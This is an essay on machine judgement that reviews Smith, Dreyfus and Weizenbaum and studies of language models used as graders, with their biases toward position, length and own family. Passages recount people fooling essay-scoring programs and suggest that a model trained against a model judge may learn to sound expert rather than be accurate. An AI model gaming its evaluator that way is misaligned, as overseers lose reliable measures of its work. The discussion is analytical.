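If machines can do so much without judging as people do, perhaps judgement is not mainly about getting the right answer. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took roughly this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgment" for thought in which the thinker is committed to the world and takes responsibility for getting it right.

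Reckoning is broader than calculation, if calculation means applying explicit rules. Smith thought early AI had failed because it assumed that the world comes already divided into neat objects and properties. Neural networks do better because they can work with a mass of fine detail before anybody has divided it up. He fully acknowledged this but still classed their work as reckoning.

The X-ray networks help to show why. A network takes in an image and produces an estimate. A radiologist also knows that the image is supposed to show her patient's condition and may not, because the machine may be faulty or the film may belong to someone else. If her reading of the image conflicts with what she finds in the patient, she gives up the reading. Smith thought that a system could do this only if it distinguished its picture of the world from the world itself, and cared whether the picture was right.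 He did not rule out such a machine, but he saw no sign that existing methods were leading to one.

For Smith, judgment requires much more than the ability to assess a case without following a rule. AlphaZero arguably has that ability within chess, but it is far from his idea of a responsible thinker. So a machine may well judge in the ordinary sense but not in Smith's. His sense is important for deciding whom to trust, but it makes the claim that computers cannot judge much harder to check, because a committed radiologist and an uncommitted program may give the same answer in every case anyone examines.

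### Do language models have a world?

Language models have revived the argument because they seem good at exactly the things Dreyfus said computers could not do. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. He points to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. To interpret "pen" in "The book is in the pen", the network turns every word into lists of numbers. It multiplies a list for "pen" with one for each of the other words to get a score s, and then gives each word a weight:

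weight of a word = e^s ÷ (the sum of e^s over all the words)

If "book" scored 2 and "the" scored 0, and there were no other words, "book" would get a weight of 0.88 and "the" 0.12. "Book" would then have much more influence on how the network represents "pen". Training sets the numbers that produce the scores, so nobody has to specify which words matter. Real models repeat this step many times, but a single step shows how they can find relevant words without the regress of rules.

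Shakeri thinks models still lack care, Heidegger's term for people's concern with their own limited lives. A model can give one reading of a situation a probability of 60% and another 40%, but in his view it cannot recognize when a situation calls for commitment rather than a probability, or when it is pursuing the wrong goal. One of his examples is a program that cuts a hospital's costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. The program does what its designers asked and has nothing at stake that would make it stop.

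*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Wittgenstein to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that meaning and accountability in a conversation with a language model lie entirely on the human side, because taking part in a language requires things that no improvement in the technology would supply.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, go further and say that the missing concern explains the models' mistakes. A model asked what Aristotle learned from Galileo may describe the influence fluently, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. Ackermann and Emanuilov say this happens because a model relates words only to other words, in a "flat" space with no built-in order of time. They expect similar trouble with "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close", where the reader has to know about heat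 to see what "it" means.

### The case on the other side

Dreyfus said that programs lacked people's knowledge of how big books and pens are. Defenders of language models can reply that later programs did well on tests of such knowledge, though they had never handled an object. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at Toronto, proposed testing programs on pairs of sentences that call for it. In one pair, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small, and the program has to say what "it" is. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that by 2019 several language models were right more than 90% of the time after extra training. They did not think this showed that the models had common sense.

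There is also evidence against the claim that models have no order of time. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT examined the activity inside the Llama 2 language models as they processed the names of historical figures. A simple linear formula applied to that activity could estimate when each person had died. The models therefore contained information about time in an orderly form, though a model might still fail to use it when asked about Aristotle and Galileo.

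Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that current models are less likely to make the Aristotle mistake, but they attribute this to later training and other additions that "mask" the limitation. If they count wrong answers as evidence of the limitation and dismiss correct ones as masking, no set of answers could count against their theory. They are also mistaken to say that a model has no option but to continue. It can output "I don't know", and developers can train it to do so more often.

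Shakeri avoids this difficulty because he does not offer care as a rival to the technical explanations of why programs go wrong. But then it is unclear what his theory predicts. A current language model asked to design the cost-cutting program may well raise the objection about expensive patients itself. Shakeri could say that the model is only repeating what people have written. But people also learn most of their moral objections from other people, so he would need to explain what they do beyond repeating an objection when they raise one.

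It is not obvious that people judge better because they can suffer if they are wrong. Courts remove judges who have something at stake in a case. Many of Meehl's clinicians presumably cared about their patients, yet the formulas he compared them with were usually at least as accurate. The Dreyfus brothers' better argument was that elation and remorse help people to learn, as Benner found with nurses. But AlphaZero learned only from whether it had won, drawn or lost. In a note to his 2007 paper, Hubert Dreyfus suggested that Freeman's model needed a similar addition, in which the brain learns what reward to expect and changes course when the expected reward falls. He did not say why a number could not serve as the reward in a machine.

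*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a middle position on the wider question of whether language models have minds. It examines two arguments against the view that they do, one that their abilities break down in unusual cases and the other that a humbler account explains how they produce their answers. It finds neither conclusive, because people make strange mistakes too, and a mechanical account of how someone reached an answer does not by itself show that no thinking took place. The paper allows that a model may have beliefs in an undemanding sense, but is more cautious about consciousness. Care in Heidegger's sense is surely among the more demanding things one could attribute to a machine, and the test results do not show that language models have it.

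### What happens with unfamiliar problems?

Perhaps language models do well only because someone has already written about almost everything they are asked. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026; not Brian Cantwell Smith) develop this suspicion into a mathematical argument that general AI is impossible. A program that learns from data is reliable only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases that do not.

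Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the danger of relying on averages with a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. After one round, £100 becomes £150 or £60, which averages £105, so the bet looks good. But a player who wins once and loses once has £90, and most people who keep playing will end up with almost nothing. The average over many players is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them. Processes like this are called non-ergodic, and they think that people and their surroundings are full of them.

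But people also have only past experience to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond to such situations "without any preparation", but they do not explain why a brain could do this and a network could not. They criticise several popular tests because models had seen the answers or because the tests were faulty, but acknowledge that bad tests do not prove their own thesis. They also predict that machines will fail tests whose problems are constantly renewed and kept out of the training data.

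ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on games the Foundation had not published.

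That is strong evidence against the idea that models can deal only with what they have seen before. It also bears directly on judgement, because a player who is not told the goal has to work out what matters. Dreyfus thought that only people could discover their goals along the way, but a program that gets through an unexplained game is doing something similar on a small scale.

The same model scored 99.9% on the same day when the Foundation ran it with different software, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the information the model keeps available as it plays. Collins had warned that machines get credit for work that people partly do, and here the engineers' work raised the score by 37 percentage points. The Foundation did not claim that the result showed general intelligence. Each game also has a definite way to win, which its designers chose in advance. A manager deciding whether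 to expand her factory has to decide for herself what would count as success, and she may never find out whether she achieved it.

Research is more like the manager's problem. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is consistent with the models being better at carrying out a project than at judging whether it has produced anything worth reporting. But there were only two projects, and the researchers had already answered the same questions in their own way. Other experts might have disagreed with them, and no score could settle the matter.

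## Can a language model evaluate work as a human judge does?

Language models now write far more than experts can read, so developers often use other models to grade the output. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) put the cost of having a clinician assess one medical answer at $9.17, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive of their models. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), companies also use model judges to moderate content, check quality and provide feedback for training other models.

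Grading seems to need judgement, since no rule settles whether an essay deserves a B or whether a medical summary leaves out something important. But a program can match graders' marks without judging anything, as essay-scoring programs showed long before language models.

### Marking essays by counting

In 1966 Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, described a program that marked school essays. It measured features such as the number of words, the number of commas and the average word length, and combined them in a formula that Page had fitted to human graders' marks. He chose these features because students who write well also tend to write more, in longer words and more complicated sentences, though he knew that commas themselves do not make an essay good. The program agreed with individual graders about as closely as the graders agreed with one another.

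Page's formula was a statistical prediction rule like those Meehl studied, but it was easier to cheat because a student can add commas to an essay, while a prisoner cannot change the past that a parole formula uses. In 2001 the American Educational Testing Service published the results of a study in which it had invited outsiders to fool its scoring program. One of them got the top mark by repeating the same few paragraphs 37 times. Les Perelman, a former director of MIT's writing programme, later worked with students on a program that takes up to three keywords and generates grammatical nonsense full of rare words. In 2014 a commercial scoring program gave one of these essays 5.4 out of 6. Teachers also give credit for length and vocabulary, but they would have noticed that the essay made no sense.

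### How a model judge works

A language model processes the whole text instead of a few counts, so it can usually tell sense from nonsense. Suppose a hospital wants to check the summaries that a program writes when patients go home. It could set up a model judge like this:

1. A developer writes a prompt that contains the text, the criterion and the form the answer should take. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, describe three common forms. The judge can give one summary a score, say from 1 to 5 for how succinct it is. It can compare two summaries for the same patient and pick the better organised one. Or it can pass or fail a text, depending on whether it contains an error.
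2. The developer may add a rubric, and also a reference answer if a correct one exists. Without a reference answer, the model has to rely on what it already knows.
3. The model outputs a verdict, often with an explanation. For comparisons, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the judge twice with the two texts in opposite orders. If its preference changes with the order, the developer should record a tie or ask a person.
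4. The developer combines the verdicts, for instance by averaging over several criteria, several runs or several models.
5. Experts grade a sample of the same texts without seeing the model's verdicts, and the developer compares the two sets of grades.

The texts in the last step should be different from those the developer used to improve the prompt. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, for example, the researchers developed their prompt on 45 conversations and then compared the judge with people on a separate set.

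Many checks of model judges against human experts are small. *Solver to System* (2026) used a model judge to assess whether other models had correctly explained the faults in physics simulations. The judge was given a correct version of each simulation and a person's note about the expected symptom, which made its task much easier. An expert then independently assessed 20 of the explanations and disagreed with the judge twice about whether an explanation contained an incorrect claim. This is reassuring, but with 20 cases the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

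In the best-known early study, from 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, it agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. But GPT-4 misgraded 14 of 20 mathematics cases, even where it could solve the problem itself, because the wrong answers misled it. When it was given a reference answer, it misgraded only three. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the 85% figure helped make model judges popular, and people still report agreement in this form.

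### What does 85% agreement mean?

Suppose an expert and a model judge each grade the same 200 answers, and each passes 90% of them.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge passes | 165 | 15 |
| Model judge fails | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But two graders who passed 90% of answers at random would also agree most of the time. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree on 82% of answers by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

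κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because, as the table shows, the judge catches only five of the 20 answers that the expert failed. A program that passed every answer would catch none of those 20, yet it would agree with the expert 90% of the time, more often than the judge does.

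The same 85% can also be a good result. If there are no ties and each chatbot wins half the time, two random graders would agree on only 50% of pairs, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. A percentage of agreement therefore means little without knowing how often each verdict occurs.

A problem with kappa is that it drops sharply when nearly all the answers fall into one category. Pakull and colleagues instead used Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above it is about 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement on a common scale. Neither coefficient is wrong, but a hospital needs the table itself to know how many bad answers will get through.

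In Pakull's pass-or-fail test, six model judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients, with several versions of the prompt. Their agreement with experts, measured by Gwet's coefficient, was typically about 0.84, but they caught between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest coefficient, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms. Anyone who chose a judge by its agreement with experts would therefore have rejected the one that caught the most harmful errors.

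Agreement can also be high because both graders make the same mistakes. Williams and colleagues found that model judges agreed with one another more than clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53 for pairs of models, 0.32 for pairs of clinicians and 0.22 for a model paired with a clinician. Agreement between models is therefore not a reliable sign that they are right.

### How close do model judges come to experts?

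Williams and colleagues collected questions that community health workers in Rwanda had asked about their patients. Clinicians and language models answered them. Six other clinicians and five model judges then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the eleven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians, and GPT-5 was much harsher.

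A judge that cannot tell answers apart is much harder to correct than a lenient one. If a judge gives every answer half a point too much, the ranking is still right, and a developer can subtract the half-point. The models gave almost every answer a perfect score on the criterion of possible bias against some group of patients. The clinicians disagreed with one another about this criterion, so it is not certain that the models missed real bias, but scores that hardly vary cannot help anyone find it.

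The German study by Pakull and colleagues is less encouraging. They tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. For each kind of grading, they took a model that had done comparatively well as a judge and measured how often its results differed from the expert panel's. The scores differed in 57% of cases and the chosen winners in 42% of comparisons.

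The 57% is less bad than it sounds, because individual experts also differ from the panel. On summaries of nursing notes, experts typically differed from it by 0.82 of a point, and most of the model judges did about as well. But on summaries of medical reports, experts typically differed by only 0.53, and every model judge did significantly worse. Both this study and the Rwandan one tested models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

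In the study by Pakull's group, the average error of the model judges' single scores fell slightly as the experts agreed more. The group reports that these scores diverged from the experts' most where the experts were unanimous, but the measure behind this claim compares the judge's score with the spread of the experts' scores. If the experts give 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives 3 is within the spread, whereas if they all give 4, the same score counts fully against it. In comparisons between two summaries, where the measure is simpler, the judges did much better once most of the experts agreed.

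Combining several judges can improve accuracy when their mistakes are unrelated. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Artificial Authority* describes an early success by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of small models agreed with people on trivia questions more closely than GPT-4 did, with a kappa of 0.91 against 0.84. Panels helped much less in the newer medical studies. The best panel in Rwanda matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, and the panel in Germany was no better than a single judge. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the judges share, such as giving full marks for avoiding bias when they aren't deserved.

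### Position, length and family

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures a judge's biases with pairs of answers that should tie. To test for position bias, the researchers show the judge the same answer twice. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the first copy minus the share in which it prefers the second. A judge that picks the first copy in 40% of pairs, picks the second in 10%, and otherwise calls a tie has a bias of 0.3.

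With real texts, Pakull and colleagues found that reversing the order of two discharge summaries changed the verdict in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these pairs may have been close, and a model that rarely declares a tie still has to pick one. But the errors did not balance out. One medical model agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human doctor's summary came first, and only 30% of the time when it came second.

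Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be more complete. In Rwanda, the clinicians and GPT-5 both slightly preferred longer answers. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for both, but by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Nearly all the judges were also too lenient when asked specifically about irrelevant content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text together were even more susceptible to length than to position. This is a milder form of the weakness in Page's essay program, and students could exploit it in the same way.

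Model judges may also favour their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to establish, because a model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. Some studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoid this problem by using questions with answers that anyone can check. If a judge prefers an answer from its own model family even when that answer is wrong, the answer's quality can't explain the preference.

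In the Rwandan study, clinicians favoured answers from their own group more strongly than any model did. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high when another clinician had written the answer, compared with 1.66 times for Gemini when the answer came from its own model family. The clinicians may have recognised a colleague's style, or local knowledge that the models lacked, and the odds do not show which.

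The German experts preferred the doctor's discharge summary 85% of the time, against 66% for the model judge that agreed with them most. One of the six judges had written the competing summaries, but others were more inclined to choose them over the doctor's. Pakull and colleagues therefore think the judges were rewarding a style that models share rather than recognising their own work. If they are right, a different company's model is a poor substitute for an independent grader.

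A person who challenges a grade expects the grader to reconsider it, and to change it only for a good reason. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine model judges on this by challenging their verdicts on 14 kinds of task. None was consistently good at both keeping correct verdicts and correcting wrong ones. Most model judges give one verdict and are never challenged, so this weakness may not matter for ranking chatbots. It would matter a great deal if a company used a model to decide appeals against its removal of people's posts.

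### What a rubric does

A rubric is an attempt to turn judgement into calculation. Suppose a health worker asks how to treat a feverish child, and clinicians write a rubric for this one question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the right drug | 5 |
| Gives the dose for the child's weight | 5 |
| Lists the signs that mean the child must go to hospital | 4 |
| Recommends an unnecessary antibiotic | −3 |

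An answer that gives the right drug and dose, omits the danger signs and adds the antibiotic gets 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 points out of 14. Readers can see where it lost points, and two graders who disagree can identify the criterion they disagree on. A criterion such as "gives the dose" also makes a grader much less likely to be swayed by an answer's length or style.

OpenAI used rubrics of this kind in HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, which is older than several of the models they tested, matched clinicians on all 34 HealthBench criteria on which OpenAI compared them. The researchers' own rubric applied the same eleven general criteria to every question, such as whether an answer agreed with medical consensus, and each needed a score from 1 to 5. They think this difference in rubrics needs investigating.

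The likely explanation is that the HealthBench clinicians had already done most of the judging. If the health worker mentions that the child vomits up every tablet, a clinician writing a rubric for this case can add a criterion about it, and the model only has to check whether the answer meets that criterion. With a general rubric, the model has to identify the vomiting as important. A hospital checking thousands of new answers a day cannot have clinicians write a rubric for each one, so it needs a general rubric, and the models did worse with those.

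More detailed rules do not necessarily bring a model's scores closer to those of experts. When Pakull and colleagues gave their model judges explicit rules for applying each criterion, the models' single scores moved further from the experts'. Examples of graded texts brought most of the models closer. The researchers suspect that the rules replaced a workable understanding of words like "thorough" that the models had picked up in training, while the examples refined it. The Dreyfus brothers had made a similar claim about human learners, who they said get better at telling cases apart by seeing more of them. But on the pass-or-fail test, the rules helped four of the models catch more errors. Rules may work better for finding a specific kind of mistake than for judging overall quality.

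A rubric can also consistently reward the wrong thing. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) used one to grade reviews of scientific papers. Reviews by AI systems got high marks on several dimensions, but the researchers concluded that a well-prompted model could produce the form of analysis without having done any. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, they suggest that being able to say what would change the verdict is a better sign that a reviewer understands the paper. A model could learn to write such sentences too, so somebody would have to check whether its verdict changed when the paper did.

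Landgrebe and Smith connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They cite evidence that citations and formatting affect the scores model judges give, whether or not the content is correct. A model trained to score well with such a judge may learn to sound like an expert faster than it learns medicine.

### Do model judges only imitate judgement?

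All these faults could in principle shrink as models improve. A group around Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, has a more basic objection, which began with an experiment on news sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked six models to rate the home pages of 2,286 news outlets as reliable or unreliable. They compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets on matters such as accuracy, corrections and ownership.

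The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less accurate with reliable outlets, and two models classified about a third of these as unreliable. Most models made this error more often with outlets on the political right than with those in the centre or on the left, perhaps because those on the right share some vocabulary with conspiracy sites. The models also differed on borderline cases. Of the outlets to which a second rating service gave a medium score, two models classified about three-quarters as unreliable, while another classified close to half that way.

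The researchers then gave the models only an outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many outlets it found, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Loru and colleagues took this as a sign that the models might be recalling associations from their training instead of evaluating the page. This seems right, but people also rely on what they already know about a source. Quattrociocchi's own account of the research in Scientific American, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, lists a source's reputation among the things a human reader considers. An editor who knows a newspaper well could also rate it from its address.

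The wording of the task also matters here. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the prompt, which told the models to base their answer on the contents of the page and allowed only "reliable" or "unreliable". In the version of the task that gave only an address, the models had no contents to judge, and the required format did not let them say so, as a careful person would have.

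Fifty people in Rome and agents based on one Gemini model followed the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to openness about who owned the outlet, while the people gave more to emotional language and professional writing.

Quattrociocchi's article describes people checking claims against what they know of the world while models follow patterns of words. But on the 27 Italian outlets that both the people and the agents rated, the people's verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets but also rejected many good ones. They were also closer to professional fact-checkers in considering who owned the outlet, while the people relied more on how the writing sounded. Few of the people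 are likely to have had much practice at rating news sources, so the experiment provides little evidence about expert judgement. But it does not show that ordinary people evaluate sources while models only appear to.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) turned the objection into a general theory. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a situation to reaching a verdict that reflects one's values, and argue that a language model has only a statistical counterpart to each. For example, people notice when they are unsure and can decline to judge, whereas on their account a model's "I'm not sure" is only another likely string of words. They use the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and a person feels she knows something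 without having judged it.

They add that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate. No test of accuracy can then refute the theory, but the complaint shifts from the model to the person using it. A teacher who copies a model's correct grades has not judged the essays, but the same would be true if she had copied a colleague's. The harm is that she no longer evaluates the essays herself, which is a good reason to worry about how people use model judges but does not show what happens inside the model.

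Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose more informative tests of whether a model asks for missing information, declines to answer when it should, and keeps to the right conclusion when a familiar correlation no longer holds. These are good tests of any judge. But they trace the problem to how language models are built, so it is unclear what they would say about a model that passed every test.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies a compact component in the middle and later layers of several models, which the researchers call a "Latent Evaluator". It carries a signal about how good a text is, which the model then turns into a score or a choice. Some inconsistency between these formats arises in this last step. A model may therefore form something like an assessment and then express it badly, rather than only continuing the text with words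 that sound like a verdict. But the signal could respond more to fluency than to truth, so finding it does not show that the model assesses texts for the right reasons.

### Is reliable performance enough?

Someone who only needs accurate grades can reply that none of this matters. A thermometer is useful without understanding what a fever is. Meehl's formulas had no understanding of students or prisoners, but their predictions were at least as accurate as those of most professionals. If a model's grades are as close to the experts' as the experts' are to one another, it would be odd to reject them because of how the model produced them.

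This is a strong reply, and the evidence from Rome does not refute it. But a record of reliability covers only cases like those tested. Page's formula was reliable as long as students wrote for their teachers, and anyone who understood how it worked could have predicted that repeated paragraphs would fool it. Knowing how a judge reaches its verdicts also helps predict where its record will no longer apply. A model that rates familiar newspapers by reputation may do well on every outlet in the test and fail on a new one, or on an old one that a dishonest owner has just bought.

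The reply also depends on someone having established the right grades. Anyone can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but the standard for a discharge summary is a panel of experts, who have to keep grading new summaries as treatments and models change. Pakull and colleagues suggest using model judges to rank versions of a program, provided developers report the judges' known biases, or to pick out summaries for a clinician to review. They do not think the judges they tested are safe to use alone.

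However, if clinicians review only the answers that the model flags, they will never see its worst mistakes. In the example of the 200 answers, the 180 that the model passed included 15 of the 20 that the expert failed. The hospital would find them only if someone also read a random sample of those 180.

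## Should computers judge even where they can?

If a model's decisions were as good as the best experts', most organisations would see little reason to keep paying the experts. Joseph Weizenbaum thought some tasks, such as judging people in court or treating the mentally ill, should stay with humans even if a computer had a perfect record at them.

### What Weizenbaum objected to

Weizenbaum's objection grew out of his own program, ELIZA. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it, and it disturbed him more when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested in 1966 that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. He also had a personal reason for speaking out. *Judging Computation* quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum, who was born in Germany, said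 that the behaviour of German academics under Hitler weighed on him and that he could not sit by while MIT behaved in the same way.

Weizenbaum's book is long and full of digressions, but Buchanan (1976) reduced its main argument to three steps in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Bruce Buchanan helped design MYCIN, so he belonged to the field Weizenbaum was attacking.

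1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any part of human experience that no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with the people who have them.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he thought its intelligence would always be "alien" to some human affairs, because its experience of the world must differ from that of people, who grow up among other people.

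The argument also needs the premise that deciding about someone without fully understanding him treats him as less than a whole person. This is too strong as it stands. A magistrate who fines forty motorists in a morning does not fully understand any of them, and Buchanan pointed out that people want to be anonymous when they vote. Weizenbaum partly allowed for this, writing that a surgeon needs psychological distance from the patient while cutting but should keep some sense of the patient as a whole person. He worried most that a computer therapist would lead patients to think of themselves as mere objects. He answered the question of what could be wrong with such a therapist if it cured people by saying that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders.

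This is partly a prediction about patients, so researchers can test it. In a trial published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, or went on a waiting list. Those who used it improved more, and described a bond with it about as strong as patients usually report with human therapists. They don't seem to have felt like objects. Weizenbaum might have answered that ELIZA's users felt a bond too, and that this was what alarmed him.

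His book also gives two incompatible reasons for keeping computers out of court. He says computers reach even correct decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A few lines later he says we ought not *now* to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since we do not *now* know how to make them wise. The word "now" suggests that he might change his mind if computers became wise, but "always and necessarily" rules this out.

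Moor assessed computers by their record and their justifications, and he rejected the stricter version. But he wanted people to keep control of their basic goals and values. This exception is sensible because someone has to decide what counts as a good decision before a program can build up a record of making them.

Weizenbaum's better argument was about responsibility. As Buchanan summarised it, programs are often so complex that nobody understands the basis of their decisions, and managers and physicians then stop feeling responsible for the consequences. This objection holds whether or not computers are alien or unwise, and it applies even to a program with an excellent record, because somebody still has to answer to the people whose cases it gets wrong.

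### What does a judge know?

According to Weizenbaum's book, John McCarthy once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called asking the question "a monstrous obscenity". Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* applies the phrase to the idea of a computer serving as a judge, therapist or teacher, but in the book it refers to McCarthy's question.

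McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", called Weizenbaum's work "moralistic and incoherent". He stood by his question, provided it asked what we could not *eventually* tell a computer, and especially if it covered only things that one person can reliably teach another. This conceded a lot, because on the Dreyfus brothers' account, much of what an experienced judge knows cannot be taught by telling. McCarthy's question is also dated, because nobody has to tell a language model how to recognise a weak alibi. It can learn from more court rulings than any judge could read, although a ruling contains only what its author chose to write down.

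After Weizenbaum replied to a draft of the review, McCarthy answered him within two days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He denied that a difference in experience would stop computers from understanding people, citing people who can neither see nor hear but develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that someone can do without two important senses, but a deaf and blind child still has a body and grows up with people who look after her, and Weizenbaum was talking about a machine that has neither. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round* (1986), McCarthy still set no limit on how well we might come to understand humans and put that understanding into a program.

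McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on what anyone should do in 1976. McCarthy did not support any existing plan for a computer therapist, and thought work on one premature until people understood the mind better. He challenged Weizenbaum to debate whether even trying would be immoral if researchers tested the program for benefits and side effects like any other treatment. Requiring such tests is reasonable in medicine, where a clinical trial can show whether patients recover. The requirement is much harder to meet in a criminal court, because no later event shows whether four years was the right sentence.

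### Must a judge explain herself?

Buchanan's strongest complaint was about Weizenbaum's suggestion that scientists might stop dangerous research out of an obligation so basic that nobody should have to explain it. Buchanan replied that the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions unless scientists gave reasons for theirs. Weizenbaum also urged people to listen to their "inner voice", but Buchanan felt no safer knowing that somebody had consulted his conscience, since nobody else could know what he had heard.

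The Dreyfus brothers similarly thought that bureaucratic societies were in danger of losing expertise. When a decision affects many people, the public wants the reasoning to be explicit and logical, so that everybody can argue about its parts. An institution that demands such reasoning will tend to reward people who calculate well, and over time fewer people will acquire the experience to do anything else. Their ballistics expert was an early example, since a jury would listen only to his arguments.

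There is some evidence that people lose skills when a machine does part of their work. In 2025, researchers reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics adopted it. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed. It also supports only part of the warning, because the doctors had got used to having help, but nobody had asked them to explain themselves.

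The usual objection to unexplained judgement is that it can hide bias. A defendant's accent or skin colour may affect a judge's sense of the whole situation without her realising it. If she says only that she has seen thousands of cases and is sure, the defendant has no reasoning to contest and a higher court has none to review. The Dreyfus brothers could answer that written reasons are often made up afterwards. If they are right, a judge's explanation can hide bias too, and courts need some other way to find it, such as giving many judges the same case but varying a single fact.

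### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a conviction for war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The judges' decisions depended strongly on how sympathetic the defendant was, while precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, however, the judges discussed law and policy and barely mentioned the defendant's character.

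In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result with the 31 judges. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist judge, one who applies the law and ignores everything else. Students in the same experiment had also followed precedent.

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. The Dreyfus model fits the second reading rather well. In that model, students follow the rule because they are still learning, experienced judges have moved beyond it, and the language model behaves like a very well-read student.

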